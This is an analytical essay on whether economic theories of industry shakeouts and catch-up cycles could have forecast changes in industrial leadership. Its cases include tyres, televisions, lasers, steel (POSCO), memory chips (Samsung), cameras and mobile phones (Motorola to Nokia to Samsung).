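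| Industry | Years of entry | Number of entrants | Number that became leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 1901–1911 | 105 | 11 |
| Tyres | 1912–1925 | 406 | 5 |
| Televisions | 1946–1948 | 72 | 7 |
| Televisions | 1949–1957 | 84 | 1 |

In both industries about 10% of the early entrants became leaders, compared with about 1% of the later ones. Almost no firms entered after these years. Selecting only early entrants in tyres would have ruled out most of the firms that didn't become leaders, but it would still have left 105 candidates, about nine in ten of which never reached the top.

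Experience in a related trade helps identify the firms likely to survive. The early leaders tended to be radio firms in televisions, drug and chemical firms in penicillin, and makers of other rubber goods in tyres. The evidence is most detailed for televisions, because Klepper could start from the 265 firms making radios when the television industry began. Larger firms, older firms and those that made radios for the home were more likely to move into televisions. Among the firms that did, those with the same characteristics also tended to survive longer.

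This could mean that radio firms had skills and dealers that carried over to televisions, or just that well-run companies do well in whatever they try. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, who would pick the same firms either way, unless the new product did not clearly grow out of an existing industry.

### Firms founded by people who left

The early leaders did not always keep their places. Klepper lists Locomobile, Olds Motor Works, Cadillac and Jeffery as the early leaders in cars. Later members of the top ten include Ford, Buick, Reo, Dodge and Chevrolet. Leadership in semiconductors similarly passed from electronics companies such as General Electric and RCA to newer firms such as Intel and AMD.

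Many of the new leaders were spin-offs, founded by people who had left another firm in the same industry. Ransom Olds started Reo after leaving Olds Motor Works, and the founders of Intel came from Fairchild. Klepper found that spin-offs did better than other start-ups, and that the best firms produced both more spin-offs and better ones. Firms were most likely to produce spin-offs when the firms were middle-aged or after another company had bought them.

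He attributes this to disagreements within firms. Good firms have good employees with good ideas, but managers fail to recognise some of these ideas, and employees whose ideas are turned down leave to try them. A firm's founders usually think alike, so they disagree little at first. Disagreements build up as people learn more about the business, but in a very old firm experience has settled most of them. A takeover causes new disagreements by bringing in new decision-makers.

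Spin-offs also tended to start with more money, especially in Detroit. About 54% of Detroit's car spin-offs had initial capital of more than $50,000, compared with 39% of spin-offs elsewhere, 38% of Detroit's other start-ups and 19% of other start-ups elsewhere. Klepper plausibly suggests that their backers were better judges of ideas and talent. The difference in starting capital makes it hard to say how much of a spin-off's success came from what its founders had learned and how much came from having more money.

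Spin-offs complicate the persistence forecast. In cars, the forecast failed for several early firms, including Locomobile, but their successors often came out of the old leaders and stayed nearby. Detroit had no share of the car industry at first. After one great early firm, Olds, emerged there, the city became the industry's centre, largely through spin-offs. Akron grew the same way in tyres after Goodrich, and Silicon Valley in semiconductors after Fairchild. A forecaster would have done better betting on the leading firm's town than on the firm itself, but only after the first great firm had appeared.

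### Industries where the shakeout came late or not at all

Klepper calls lasers the "exception that proves the rule". The American laser industry began in 1961, and the number of producers rose for 35 years, reaching 172 in 1996. By 2007 it had fallen to 87, while sales continued to grow.

The shakeout in lasers took so long because lasers were effectively several industries for decades. The material in a laser fixes the wavelength of its light, which largely determines its uses. Carbon dioxide lasers cut thick metal, excimer lasers treat eyes, and helium-neon lasers read barcodes. More than half of the firms that entered up to 1994 only ever made one broad type. Research on one type did little for another, so a large firm could not spread the cost of research over the whole market, and small specialists survived. In *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, Klepper and Thompson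 (2003) modelled industries like this, in which firms grow by entering new submarkets and disappear when the submarkets they serve disappear.

Around 1988 engineers found a practical way to power solid-state (crystal-based) lasers with small semiconductor lasers. Solid-state lasers became cheaper and could produce many more colours of light, so customers began switching to them from other types. Their share of all non-semiconductor lasers rose from 2% in 1994 to 40% in 2007. Research on them now brought returns across a large market, and the firms with the most sales had the most reason to do it.

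Before 1988, a laser firm's date of entry made no noticeable difference to its chance of survival. Afterwards, later entrants left sooner, and yearly exits, which had been as low as 4% of firms in 1982, ran between 10% and 22%. This fits Klepper's theory, since early entrants gained an advantage only when larger firms began to gain more from research. The pattern is harder to explain if early entrants last longer simply because the best firms enter first, as some economists think, because early laser firms should then have outlived later ones from the beginning.

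Cars may have gone through the same thing faster. Early buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol cars, which appealed to different people. Ford's Model T of 1908 was light and powerful enough to suit both town and country, and the shakeout began a year later. The television market had no such divisions. Most firms could make every version, and the number of firms peaked around 1949, only about three years after the post-war industry began.

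The process can also reverse. After the Second World War, one type of camera served both serious hobbyists and people who took snapshots. Manufacturers then developed separate cameras for the two groups, and new firms entered again. In disk drives, new firms pioneered smaller models, improved them until users of larger drives switched, and displaced the established leaders.

Turboprop aircraft engines had no shakeout in the half-century after 1948, although the usual conditions for one seemed to be present. Andrea Bonaccorsi and Paola Giuri attributed this to two factors that a forecaster who looked only at engine makers would have missed: the way the aircraft industry, which bought the engines, developed, and the network of supply relations between the two industries.

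### Faster progress and earlier shakeouts

Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that shakeouts came earlier in industries where the product's price had been falling faster. This is the best clue to when a shakeout will come that doesn't depend on spotting a particular invention.

Their explanation starts with machinery. When an industry is born, firms buy a lot of equipment at once. Technology improves, newer machines push the price down, and eventually an original machine earns less than it costs to maintain. All the original machines reach this point together. Their owners must then decide whether to reinvest, and some leave. In the model, *T*, the age at which firms replace a machine, satisfies

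((*r* + *c*) / *c*) × (*r* + *g*) = *g*e^(−*rT*) + *r*e^(*gT*)

where *r* is the interest rate, *c* is the yearly cost of maintaining a machine as a fraction of its purchase price, and *g* is the yearly rate at which technology improves and the price falls. With *r* at 5%, *c* at 10% and *g* at 5%, firms replace the first machines after about 19 years. If *g* doubles to 10%, they do so after about 12.

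Jovanovic and Tse looked for direct evidence in airlines, where there are good records of equipment age. American airlines that left the business had planes that were 17 years old on average, compared with about 10 for the survivors. But a struggling airline may fly old planes because it can't afford new ones, so these figures don't show that ageing equipment prompts firms to leave.

A forecaster could at least have measured falling prices as they happened. But the relationship between prices and shakeouts is based on only eight products, among them penicillin, televisions, zips and DDT. Gort and Klepper had shakeout dates for 39 products, but for the other 31 they had no figures on how fast prices fell beforehand. Eight products can show a tendency, but they are too few to estimate the margin of error for a predicted shakeout date.

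### Naming the survivors and the date

Television was the easiest of these industries to forecast. In 1946, someone with a directory of radio makers could have picked the largest and longest-established producers of home sets, and would probably have named most of the later leaders in television. This is close to a persistence forecast, with radio's leaders expected to lead in television too. The theory adds a reason to trust that forecast and to ignore most of the firms that entered after 1948.

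The surviving carmakers were much harder to predict. In 1900 Ford did not exist and Detroit had yet to become a centre of the industry. Even with Klepper's later findings, a forecaster could at most have known to look among people then working for the leading firms. The forecaster would also have had to decide what counts as surviving, since Olds, Cadillac, Buick and Chevrolet all lost their independence by becoming part of General Motors. Dinlersoz and MacDonald point out that the main models leave out mergers, although mergers are common during shakeouts.

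The number of producers peaked after about three years in televisions, fourteen in cars and thirty-five in lasers, so an industry's age was a poor guide to when the peak would come. A better guide would have been whether one firm's research could serve most of the market. In televisions it could from the start, and an observer could have seen that. In cars and lasers it could only after an invention, and the theory can't predict inventions. Even someone who understood at once what the new lasers of 1988 meant would have waited another eight years for the number of firms to peak.

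These forecasts also cover only American producers. Klepper lists cars, tyres and televisions among the industries in which the United States later declined. He links the decline to the fact that new firms stopped entering, which left people with unpopular ideas nowhere to pursue them. A forecast that correctly named every surviving American television maker would still have missed the Japanese firms that later took much of their market.

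## Steel and memory chips: leadership passing between countries

Counts of American firms can't explain how Japanese companies took so much of the television market. In *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, Lee and Malerba (2017) ask why the lead in an industry passes from one country to another and often moves on again a decade or two later. Theirs is the stage model most directly concerned with who leads, and steel and memory chips are among its most detailed cases.

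### Four stages and three windows

Lee and Malerba define "leadership" as a commanding position in the world market, which they judge from market shares and the opinions of industry experts. The cycle has four stages. At entry, a latecomer country's firms start producing with the help of low wages, a cheap currency or state support. During gradual catch-up, they invest, learn by producing and win market share, usually with cheaper goods. In the third stage, forging ahead, they take the lead. In the fourth, falling behind, they lose it to firms from another latecomer country.

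Low wages may get a country through the first two stages, but Lee and Malerba think they seldom put it in the lead, which requires a window of opportunity. A technological window opens when a new method makes the incumbents' experience less valuable. A demand window can be a new group of customers, rapid growth in the latecomer's home market, or a slump, when incumbents cut investment and latecomers can buy machinery and licences cheaply. Governments can open an institutional window, for instance through subsidies, research programmes or rules that favour local firms.

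Leadership then passes to the latecomer only if its firms notice the opportunity and have the skills, money and suppliers to use it, and the incumbents respond slowly or badly. Lee and Malerba call this slow or bad response the "incumbent trap". The new method may at first cost more and break down more often, so keeping the old one can be the sensible choice, as it is for the leader in Brezis and colleagues' model. Lee and Malerba concede that it is hard to tell a mistake from a decision that was rational when the firm made it.

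They also allow for four variants of the standard cycle. In an aborted catch-up, the latecomer gains ground and then stalls, as Ireland did in software. Under persistent leadership, the incumbent adapts and keeps its lead. Old and new leaders may share the market, as French and Australian winemakers did in the 1990s. A former leader may also regain first place, as the United States did in video games after losing it to Japan.

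### Steel: an Austrian furnace and a Korean bargain

In 1952 an Austrian firm brought the basic oxygen furnace into commercial use. The furnace makes steel by blowing oxygen through molten iron, and it was much cheaper to build and run than the open-hearth furnaces that American companies owned. Lee and Malerba's slides on the same research, *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in the Industry Leadership*, date the first American use to 1956 and the first Japanese use to 1957, but the furnace then spread faster in Japan. By 1965 it had reached 69% diffusion in Japan and 19% in the United States, and by 1970 the figures were 95% and 56%.

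The Japanese trade ministry negotiated with the Austrian patent holder as a single buyer for all the country's steelmakers and obtained much lower royalties. Japanese firms then solved two problems that had held the furnace back. According to research that Lee and Malerba cite, these improvements produced more than 30% of the productivity gain from the new method. Japan took the lead from the United States in about 1980.

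The difference in furnace adoption between the two countries is the best evidence in either industry that the framework could have supported a forecast, because it was plain by 1965, some fifteen years before the lead changed hands. But Japan's rapid growth weakens that evidence. Japanese steelmakers were building new mills, and new mills normally get the newest furnace. The furnace would therefore have spread faster in Japan even if managers in both countries had made identical decisions, and the growth might have given Japan the lead in any case.

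Korea's rise took a different course. POSCO, a state-owned company, began production in 1973 with capacity for 1.03 million tonnes a year and had reached 9.1 million by 1983 (The Korea Times, 2010). New technology offered an opportunity in the 1970s, as steelmakers were beginning to cast molten steel continuously instead of pouring it into separate moulds. POSCO was too inexperienced to use it and bought mature technology from Japan. It benefited instead from market conditions after the 1973 oil crisis, which let it buy old equipment cheaply.

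The slump that followed the second oil crisis in 1979 helped POSCO even more. The company was planning a second mill, at Gwangyang, and made equipment suppliers compete for the order. Established steelmakers were short of money and less reluctant than usual to sell their best technology. POSCO got a modern plant at a low price, and by 1992 the company's total capacity was 20.8 million tonnes, according to its own history. In 1998 it overtook Nippon Steel in output.

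However, the slump was worldwide, and anyone could buy cheap equipment. Lee and Malerba's slides list Brazil's steel industry as an aborted catch-up. A forecaster in 1980 who had the framework and knew about the slump would still have needed a way to tell that Korea would take better advantage of the slump than Brazil.

The 1980 change of leader was between countries, whereas the 1998 change was between two companies. Japan went on making more steel than Korea after POSCO passed Nippon Steel in 1998, and China had already become the largest steelmaking country in 1996. Someone who correctly forecast POSCO's rise could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which country would make the most steel.

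### Memory chips: Japan's two generations at once

Most of the competition in memory was over DRAMs, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. A new generation arrived every three or four years, with four times the capacity of the last. For much of the 1970s, Japanese firms would nearly match the current American chip, and then American firms would bring out the next one. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how Japanese firms caught up by developing two generations, the 16K and 64K chips, at the same time. In 1979 they had a 64K chip almost as soon as the Americans did.

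Japanese firms also put more of their research into production methods than into design, which helped them first with the older 16K chip. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese firm, and the Japanese chips were cheaper.

Making memory chips required heavy investment, and Japanese firms kept spending when American ones cut back. From 1973 to 1978, capital spending averaged 12% of sales for American producers and 17.8% for Japanese producers. Many American firms sold little except chips, so a bad year for chips left them short of cash, while NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba could draw on profits from their other electronics businesses. The Japanese government also ran a joint research project from 1976 to 1980, but researchers still disagree about how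 much it contributed. Most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAMs. Lee and Malerba date Japan's lead from 1982.

### Samsung's entry and the forecast that it would fail

In the early 1980s the Korea Development Institute, a public research body, sent the government a confidential report on whether Korea could have a semiconductor industry. The conditions for one were a population of more than 100 million, income per person above $10,000, and a home market able to absorb more than half of production. Japan was the only country in East Asia that met them. A senior economic official privately predicted that Samsung's chip venture would be its founder's first business failure.

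This forecast, which named a country and gave reasons, is one of the clearest in the history of these industries. It was wrong, but its reasons were plausible. Samsung's memory business lost money for seven years in a row and could have closed without support from the rest of the group.

Samsung largely repeated Japan's strategy, but with more risk. It made its first 64K chip in 1984 and later developed the 4M and 16M generations almost at the same time. Korean producers invested more than half of their sales revenue during the 1980s. Samsung also made two risky technical choices at the end of that decade.

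Samsung's first bet was on larger wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips. A plant for 8-inch wafers cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as one for 6-inch wafers, but each wafer produced 1.8 times as much, so output per dollar spent on the plant was about 29% higher (1.8 ÷ 1.4). Because the industry was in recession and suppliers were offering discounts on untried machines, Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much, which raised the gain to 50%.

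The second bet was on how to fit more memory cells onto a chip that had run out of flat surface. Producers could dig trenches into the silicon or stack cells on top of one another. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Samsung and Hitachi chose stacks. Trenches proved hard to mass-produce, and Toshiba and NEC had to switch to stacks halfway through. Because the leading firms had split evenly, an outsider would have struggled to know that Samsung was right.

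A trade dispute between the United States and Japan also helped Korean chipmakers. In 1986 the two countries signed an agreement that in effect set a minimum price for DRAM, to stop Japanese firms from undercutting American ones. Prices of 256K chips stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese producers made an estimated $3–4 billion in unexpected profits, but Korean newcomers could also sell at those prices, and they earned back some of their investment. A forecaster would have had to foresee both the agreement and its unintended benefit to a country that had not signed it.

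Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest memory maker in 1993. Lee and Malerba date the shift in leadership from Japan to Korea to 1993. But Shin shows that Korea as a country did not overtake Japan until 1999, then briefly fell behind before regaining first place in 2002. As with steel, the shift to Korea comes earlier when measured by a single company rather than by country.

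Korea's memory chip industry also counts against Gerschenkron's claim that the state plays a larger role in more backward countries. Korea started much further behind in memory than Japan had, yet private business groups took the initiative and the government was sceptical. Korean steel fits the claim better, since the government created POSCO.

### Why memory stayed in Korea

Before 1993, the leading company tended to lose its place whenever the industry moved to a new generation of chip. A forecaster relying on that record would have expected another company to overtake Samsung within a few years. Instead, Korean companies have held first place for more than three decades.

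Shin gives several reasons. Samsung kept behaving like a challenger. Its yearly investment in DRAMs from 1993 to 2000 was 4.7 times the average of the four main Japanese producers, and it ran its first trials of 12-inch wafers two to four years before its competitors. Its designers and production engineers also worked together from the beginning, so it could go from a sample to mass production faster than Toshiba, even though Toshiba often produced a sample first.

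Changes in the technology also favoured the leading firm. In the early 1990s a memory chip had to meet about ten technical standards, and any firm that met them could compete on price. DDR2, a later type of DRAM, had to meet about 330. The leading firm helped write those standards, so it knew earlier what to prepare for. The growth of flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, also let Samsung use ageing DRAM lines to make a second product and get more out of each factory.

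Lee and Malerba fit this into their framework by distinguishing innovations that destroy the incumbent's skills from those that reinforce them. The distinction is useful, but nobody could have known in 1993 that the number of standards would rise so much. The framework would also have fitted equally well if Samsung had hesitated over 12-inch wafers and lost its lead to a Taiwanese firm.

### Fourteen events in six sectors

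The table below sets out the events on which Lee and Malerba base their argument.

| Sector | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 1998: Motorola to Nokia | 2012: Nokia to Samsung | |
| Memory chips | 1982: United States to Japan | 1993: Japan to South Korea | 1993–2016: no change |
| Cameras | Mid-1960s: Germany to Japan | 1980s–2010s: no change | Mid-2010s: change likely |
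| Regional jets | 1995: Fokker to Bombardier | 2005: Bombardier to Embraer | |
| Steel | 1980: United States to Japan | 1998: Nippon Steel to POSCO | |
| Wine | Mid-1990s: rise of the United States, Australia and others | Mid-2000s: return of Italy and other old producers | |

They count 11 changes of leadership, two cases of persistence and one return. According to their slides, two of the 11, in wine and in the latest camera event, were only a "substantial rise" of newcomers. That leaves nine in which one leader clearly replaced another.

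The six sectors are a biased sample because leadership had changed in all of them. The same bias appears within semiconductors, where Lee and Malerba's case covers only memory. Shin divides the industry into memory, microprocessors and custom chips. When he wrote in 2015, leadership had changed twice in memory but never in the other two, where American firms had led from the start. He concluded that successful catch-up was "more an exception than a rule".

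Selection also weakens the findings about causes. In their slides, Lee and Malerba find leapfrogging in all 11 changes, an incumbent trap in 10 and an important technological window in 7. A forecaster needs to know how often leadership changed when such a window opened. Windows also opened in periods when leadership did not change. Japanese camera makers, for example, kept their lead through the huge technological change to digital photography. The table contains no aborted attempts, although Lee and Malerba write that several latecomer countries have made one.

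The four variants make matters worse because they let the framework fit almost any outcome. The simulation in Landini, Lee and Malerba's *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (2017) can also fit almost any outcome.

Lee and Malerba can fairly reply that they were not trying to forecast. They call their approach "appreciative theorising" and say it aims at a "causal explanation of observed patterns". Studying leaders that lost their place is a reasonable way to learn how that happens. They also say that windows of opportunity tend to open unexpectedly, which implies that nobody can predict the timing. *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* similarly describes catch-up as "not deterministic" and impossible to plan in detail.

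This answers the charge that the framework failed as a forecast, but it also means that the 11 changes are no reason to expect a twelfth. Lee and Malerba do go beyond explanation in places. They conclude that a technological window may bring an incumbent down quickly, whereas a demand window usually leaves old and new leaders side by side. Researchers could test this prediction by classifying windows before the outcome is known. Lee and Malerba also made two remarks about the future, on memory chips and cameras.

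### How often leaders lose their place

The dates in the table allow a rough estimate of how well the persistence forecast would have done. The intervals between changes were 14 years in mobile phones, 11 in memory, 10 in regional jets and 18 in steel, an average of 13.25. If a leader runs the same risk every year, its chance of keeping its place for *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average number of years per change. For five years this gives e^(−5/13.25), or 69%. So even in sectors chosen because leadership had changed, a leader had about a two-in-three chance of keeping its place for five years.

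That figure is probably too low because it counts only leads that ended, which excludes, for example, Korea's long lead in memory chips. The second row of the next table also counts the years between the latest change of leader in each of the four sectors and 2016, when Lee and Malerba's data end.

| Years counted | Years per change | Keeps the lead for 5 years | Keeps the lead for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
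| Completed intervals only (53 years) | 13 | 69% | 47% |
| Adding the time since the latest change (109 years) | 27 | 83% | 69% |

Both rows are based on only four changes in leadership, so the true five-year figure for the second row could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 60% to about 95%. Dating Korea's lead in memory chips from 1999 instead of 1993 would raise the 69% only to 71%.

A prediction that the leader will change within five years therefore has odds of at least two to one against it, and probably about five to one. Over ten years the odds are closer to even. The framework would be useful if it could identify in advance the five-year periods when a change was unusually likely, but Lee and Malerba don't attempt this.

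### Memory, cameras and steel since 2017

Lee and Malerba wrote that they saw no sign of leadership in memory chips changing in the near future. Lee repeated this view in *Windows of opportunity*, an interview with Pesquisa FAPESP after a forum in August 2017. Nine years later, the prediction looks right. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue and SK hynix, the other large Korean producer, had 29%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The American firm Micron had 21%, and CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had 9%.

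The persistence forecast would have given the same answer, so this result doesn't show that the framework predicts any better. The forecast was less accurate for companies. SK hynix overtook Samsung in 2025 with the help of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use. 李 reports in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座* that SK hynix's share fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, when Samsung was back in first place. The lead changed hands twice but stayed in Korea. This may be partly because a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, in 2001 and rebuilt its production along Samsung's lines. Klepper found something similar in Detroit, where people who left the leading firms took their knowledge to nearby rivals.

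The latecomer CXMT raised its DRAM market share from 5% to 9% in a year, although its share had been 10% in the second quarter of 2026. Lee and Malerba cite research suggesting that booms favour incumbents and slumps favour challengers. CXMT's gain fits this poorly, because it came during a boom in which DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, mostly through higher prices. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to fall as its rivals ship more of the latest high-bandwidth memory.

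The framework suggests that Korea's position would be most at risk if CXMT kept investing through a slump while Samsung and SK hynix cut back, because Japan and then Korea took the lead in similar conditions. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that most of the big new memory factories should open in 2028, which could bring on such a slump.

The remark about cameras was bolder. Japan had taken the lead from Germany in the 1960s by commercialising the single-lens reflex camera, which uses a mirror to let the photographer see through the lens. Lee and Malerba judged that mirrorless cameras would destroy much of the value of the incumbents' skills, and they listed a change of leadership as "likely" in their table. Kang and Song (2017), in *Innovation and Recurring Shifts in Industrial Leadership*, went further and wrote that newcomers with mirrorless models had captured most of the market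 from the established Japanese firms.

Canon, the main incumbent, still leads. Canon (2026) reports, from its own survey, that it had the largest share of interchangeable-lens cameras in every year from 2003 to 2025. Independent estimates for digital cameras of all kinds, made by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei and reproduced in IT之家's *报告称富士超越尼康拿下2025年全球数码相机出货量第三* (2026), also put Canon first. Its share was 46.5% in 2023 and 45.7% in 2025, while Sony's fell from 27.9% to 24.6%. Samsung, which Lee and Malerba had named among the challengers, is not among the seven makers listed.

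They were partly right. Sony became a strong second, and Nikon, the other major incumbent, fell to fourth in 2025, behind Fujifilm. Sony led mirrorless camera sales in Japan that year with 29.9%, against 27.4% for Canon, according to PetaPixel's *Sony, Kodak, and DJI Were the Big Camera Market Share Winners* (2026). But Canon eventually made good mirrorless cameras too and kept its overall lead, so the persistence forecast was right about the leading company as well as the leading country.

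A far bigger change came from outside the industry. Camera shipments peaked at more than 121 million in 2010, according to Statista, and Nikkei's figures imply fewer than 10 million in 2025, a fall of more than nine-tenths. Photo Rumors' *Is the digital camera industry really recovering?* (2026) summarises a Japanese government report that attributes a decline in production beginning around 2008 to smartphones. A forecast made in 2008 that Canon would still lead in 2025 would have been correct, but it would not have predicted the market's decline.

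For steel, Lee and Malerba's table ends with POSCO in 1998, although their slides add that leadership has passed "(partly)" to China. Chinese producers supplied 12% of the steel that six South-East Asian countries imported in 2009 and 42% in 2014, according to an article in POSCO's newsroom. POSCO had bought its best plant cheaply when a slump left other steelmakers short of money. By December 2024, it was in trouble itself. Its home city was looking for ways to protect its mills from global oversupply and cheap Chinese steel, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Mobilizes Full Effort to Overcome Crisis in Steel Industry*.

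## Mobile phones: overtaking when the technology changes

Slumps helped both POSCO and Samsung's chip business, but in mobile phones the lead changed each time while a new technology was spreading through the industry. Lee and Malerba date these changes to 1998, when Nokia overtook Motorola, and 2012, when Samsung overtook Nokia. Phones are therefore a good test of leapfrogging theory, which tries to explain why a leader would leave a better technology to its rivals.

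### Why a leader may refuse a better method

Brezis and colleagues imagine two countries with equally large workforces that are equally good at producing food. They differ in manufacturing, where workers become more productive as their country gains experience, although each further year adds less than the last. In the model, neighbouring firms learn from one another through personal contact, but little of what they know reaches the other country. A country with a head start therefore takes over manufacturing, gains all the experience and moves further ahead.

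The manufacturing country also pays higher wages. Suppose consumers everywhere spend 62.5% of their income on manufactures and 37.5% on food, and each country makes only one of the two. The manufacturing country then earns 62.5% of world income, and since the two workforces are equal in size, its wage is five-thirds of the other country's.

Suppose wages are 5 an hour in one country and 3 in the other, and someone invents a manufacturing method that is new to both.

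| Country and method | Wage per hour | Units per hour | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, old method | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Follower, old method | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Leader, new method | 5 | 8 | 0.625 |
| Follower, new method | 3 | 8 | 0.375 |
| Leader, new method, if its experience carries over | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

With the old method, the leader undercuts the follower despite paying higher wages. Switching to the new method would raise the leader's cost from 0.50 to 0.625, so its firms keep the old one. The follower's firms switch because the new method lets them sell for well under the leader's cost, even though their workers still make fewer units an hour than the leader's.

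This only works if the new method is worse than the leader's old one, but not much worse. In the example it has to start at between 6 and 10 units an hour. Above 10, the leader would adopt it too, and below 6, the follower's cost would be more than 0.50. In general the condition is

(*f* / *l*) × *P* < *N* < *P*

where *f* and *l* are the follower's and leader's wages, *P* is the leader's productivity with the old method and *N* is the starting productivity of the new one. If the two wages are equal, the two limits are the same and no value of *N* lies between them. The wage gap is what gives the follower its opening.

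In the last row of the table, the leader's experience with the old method lets it start the new one at 16 units an hour, so its cost falls to about 0.31 and it keeps the market. Any starting rate above about 13.3 units an hour would be enough.

A follower that undercuts the leader overtakes it only if the new method eventually becomes more productive than the leader's. If the new method never gets beyond 9 units an hour, the follower gains some factories but remains the less productive country. If experience eventually raises the figure to 20 while the leader stays near 11, the follower moves ahead. In the full model, wages follow productivity. The follower's wage rises from three-fifths of the leader's to four-fifths as soon as it enters manufacturing, and keeps rising until the two countries have changed places. The new leader's high wages and long experience then leave it exposed to the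 next invention.

In the model, overtaking requires that the wage gap is large, the new method looks worse to experienced producers, experience with the old method is of little use with the new one, and the new method brings large gains later. Brezis and colleagues think these conditions held in the eighteenth century, when the Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and took little interest in cotton spinning. The English, who were somewhat poorer, took it up instead.

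In the model, even a far-sighted Dutch merchant would be wrong to accept a few bad years in cotton for the sake of later gains. Every firm in the country shares the experience that any one of them gains, so each does better to wait until others have lowered the cost of the new method. Because they all reason this way, nobody starts. A well-informed government could in principle pay firms to switch early, though Brezis and colleagues don't pursue the question.

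They contrast this with older theories of leapfrogging between firms, in which a company keeps what it learns to itself and a monopolist may hold back because a new product would replace one that already earns it a good profit. The contrast matters for phones because Motorola and Nokia were big enough to learn a great deal from their own production, so the reason that stops a small firm in the model from switching applies much less to them.

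### Entering early and choosing a path

Latecomers can have advantages besides low wages. The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that new technologies are unusually open to newcomers at the start. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, sets out their reasons. Specialised equipment doesn't exist yet, so every producer makes small volumes on general-purpose machines, and newcomers don't face rivals with huge, efficient plants. The technology is still unreliable and no firm dominates it, so skilled people with access to the research can catch up quickly. Established firms also have money invested in the old technology.

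Perez and Soete's argument doesn't require the newcomer to be poor, so it covers more cases than the model of Brezis and colleagues. It is also less precise, because they don't specify how much worse or better the new technology must be for the leader to ignore it.

In a 2001 study of how Korean industries caught up, Keun Lee, who later developed the catch-up cycle framework with Malerba, and Chaisung Lim distinguished three routes. A latecomer can follow the leader's path by buying an old technology, which is cheap and easy to get but usually confines the latecomer to the bottom of the market. If someone will sell it the newest technology in use, it can skip stages and match the leader's productivity while paying lower wages. Or it can create a new path by adopting a technology that the leader hasn't yet adopted. Lee counts the second and third routes as leapfrogging, but only the third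 matches the model of Brezis and colleagues.

Lee argues that latecomers should leave the leader's path because imitation brings smaller gains as the gap closes and because the leader's patents limit what they can copy. He cites research on patents in telecommunications equipment, where the Chinese firm Huawei first built heavily on the work of its Swedish rival Ericsson and later relied more on its own patents and on published science. From such cases he concludes that a different path is necessary for overtaking, but not sufficient. The cases are mostly East Asian successes, so they give little evidence of how many latecomers tried a new path and failed.

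However, he warns that a latecomer may back the wrong technology, or back the right one before there is a market for it. He thinks few firms will take these risks without government help.

Korea's entry into mobile phones shows how hard such a choice can be to score. Motorola led the industry at the time, analogue networks dominated in the United States, and Europe used a digital standard called GSM. The Korean communications ministry chose a third technology, CDMA, from the American company Qualcomm, because it used radio frequencies more efficiently and offered better and more secure calls. Samsung began working with Qualcomm on CDMA early on.

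Lee presents Korea's early move to CDMA as leapfrogging, and as a choice of technology it was. But Nokia, whose phones used GSM, became the world leader. Samsung took first place only in 2012, after a quite different change in technology. CDMA may well have taught Samsung how to make good digital phones, but a forecaster who took Korea's early move as a sign that it would lead next would have been wrong for well over a decade.

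### Motorola to Nokia

In *Successive changes in leadership in the worldwide mobile phone industry*, Giachetti and Marchi (2017) follow the industry from the early 1980s to 2012. They link Nokia's rise to three changes that happened at the same time: digital phones replaced analogue ones, ordinary people began to buy mobile phones, which had mainly been for business, and the European Union backed GSM as its only digital standard while the United States allowed several.

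Motorola kept investing heavily in analogue phones. According to research that Lee and Malerba cite, it believed that customers would accept whatever technology the leading company chose. Motorola at first seems to match the leader in the table, which keeps to the old method because it is so good at it.

The resemblance is limited, because Finland was a high-wage country in the 1990s and no large gap in labour costs let Nokia sell an inferior phone cheaply. Brezis and colleagues suggest that high rents and congestion could have the same effect as high wages when one region overtakes another, but neither obviously favoured Finland over Illinois, where Motorola had its headquarters.

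Digital technology also wasn't clearly worse at the start. Lee and Malerba write that digital standards spread quickly because they performed better. If so, Motorola misjudged either the technology or its own influence over customers, and the rational caution in the model doesn't explain its choice. Motorola also sold GSM phones, so it had not stayed out of digital technology altogether.

By 1992, Europe had publicly committed to GSM. A forecaster could have argued then that a single standard across many countries would give European manufacturers a large market in which to learn, while American firms would have to divide their efforts. That would have been a good forecast, based on the institutional and technological windows in Lee and Malerba's framework.

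The framework would not have identified Nokia, because Ericsson and Siemens had the same standard and home market, and it offers little basis for choosing among the three. A forecaster would also have had to explain why Motorola, with its experience and money, would not adapt, as Japanese camera makers later did when photography became digital.

### Nokia to Samsung and Apple

Nokia then held first place for 14 years. Someone who predicted each year from 1998 to 2011 that the current leader would still be ahead five years later would have been right the first nine times and wrong the last five.

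During the nine good years, phones gained colour screens, cameras and faster data connections. Anyone could have described each of these as a window of opportunity, but Nokia continued to do well through all of them. As late as 2008, the management writers Yves Doz and Mikko Kosonen cited the company as an example of "strategic agility". A forecaster who predicted Nokia's fall at every new technology would have been wrong several times before being right.

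The arrival of phones with touch screens and modern operating systems did bring Nokia down. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and Google offered its Android system to any manufacturer. Lee and Malerba attribute Nokia's decline to its loyalty to Symbian, an older operating system, and to its hesitation over smartphones in the early 2000s. The first explanation is more convincing. Nokia was selling smartphones years before Apple, but Symbian dated from the era of keypads, whereas Google had designed Android for touch screens.

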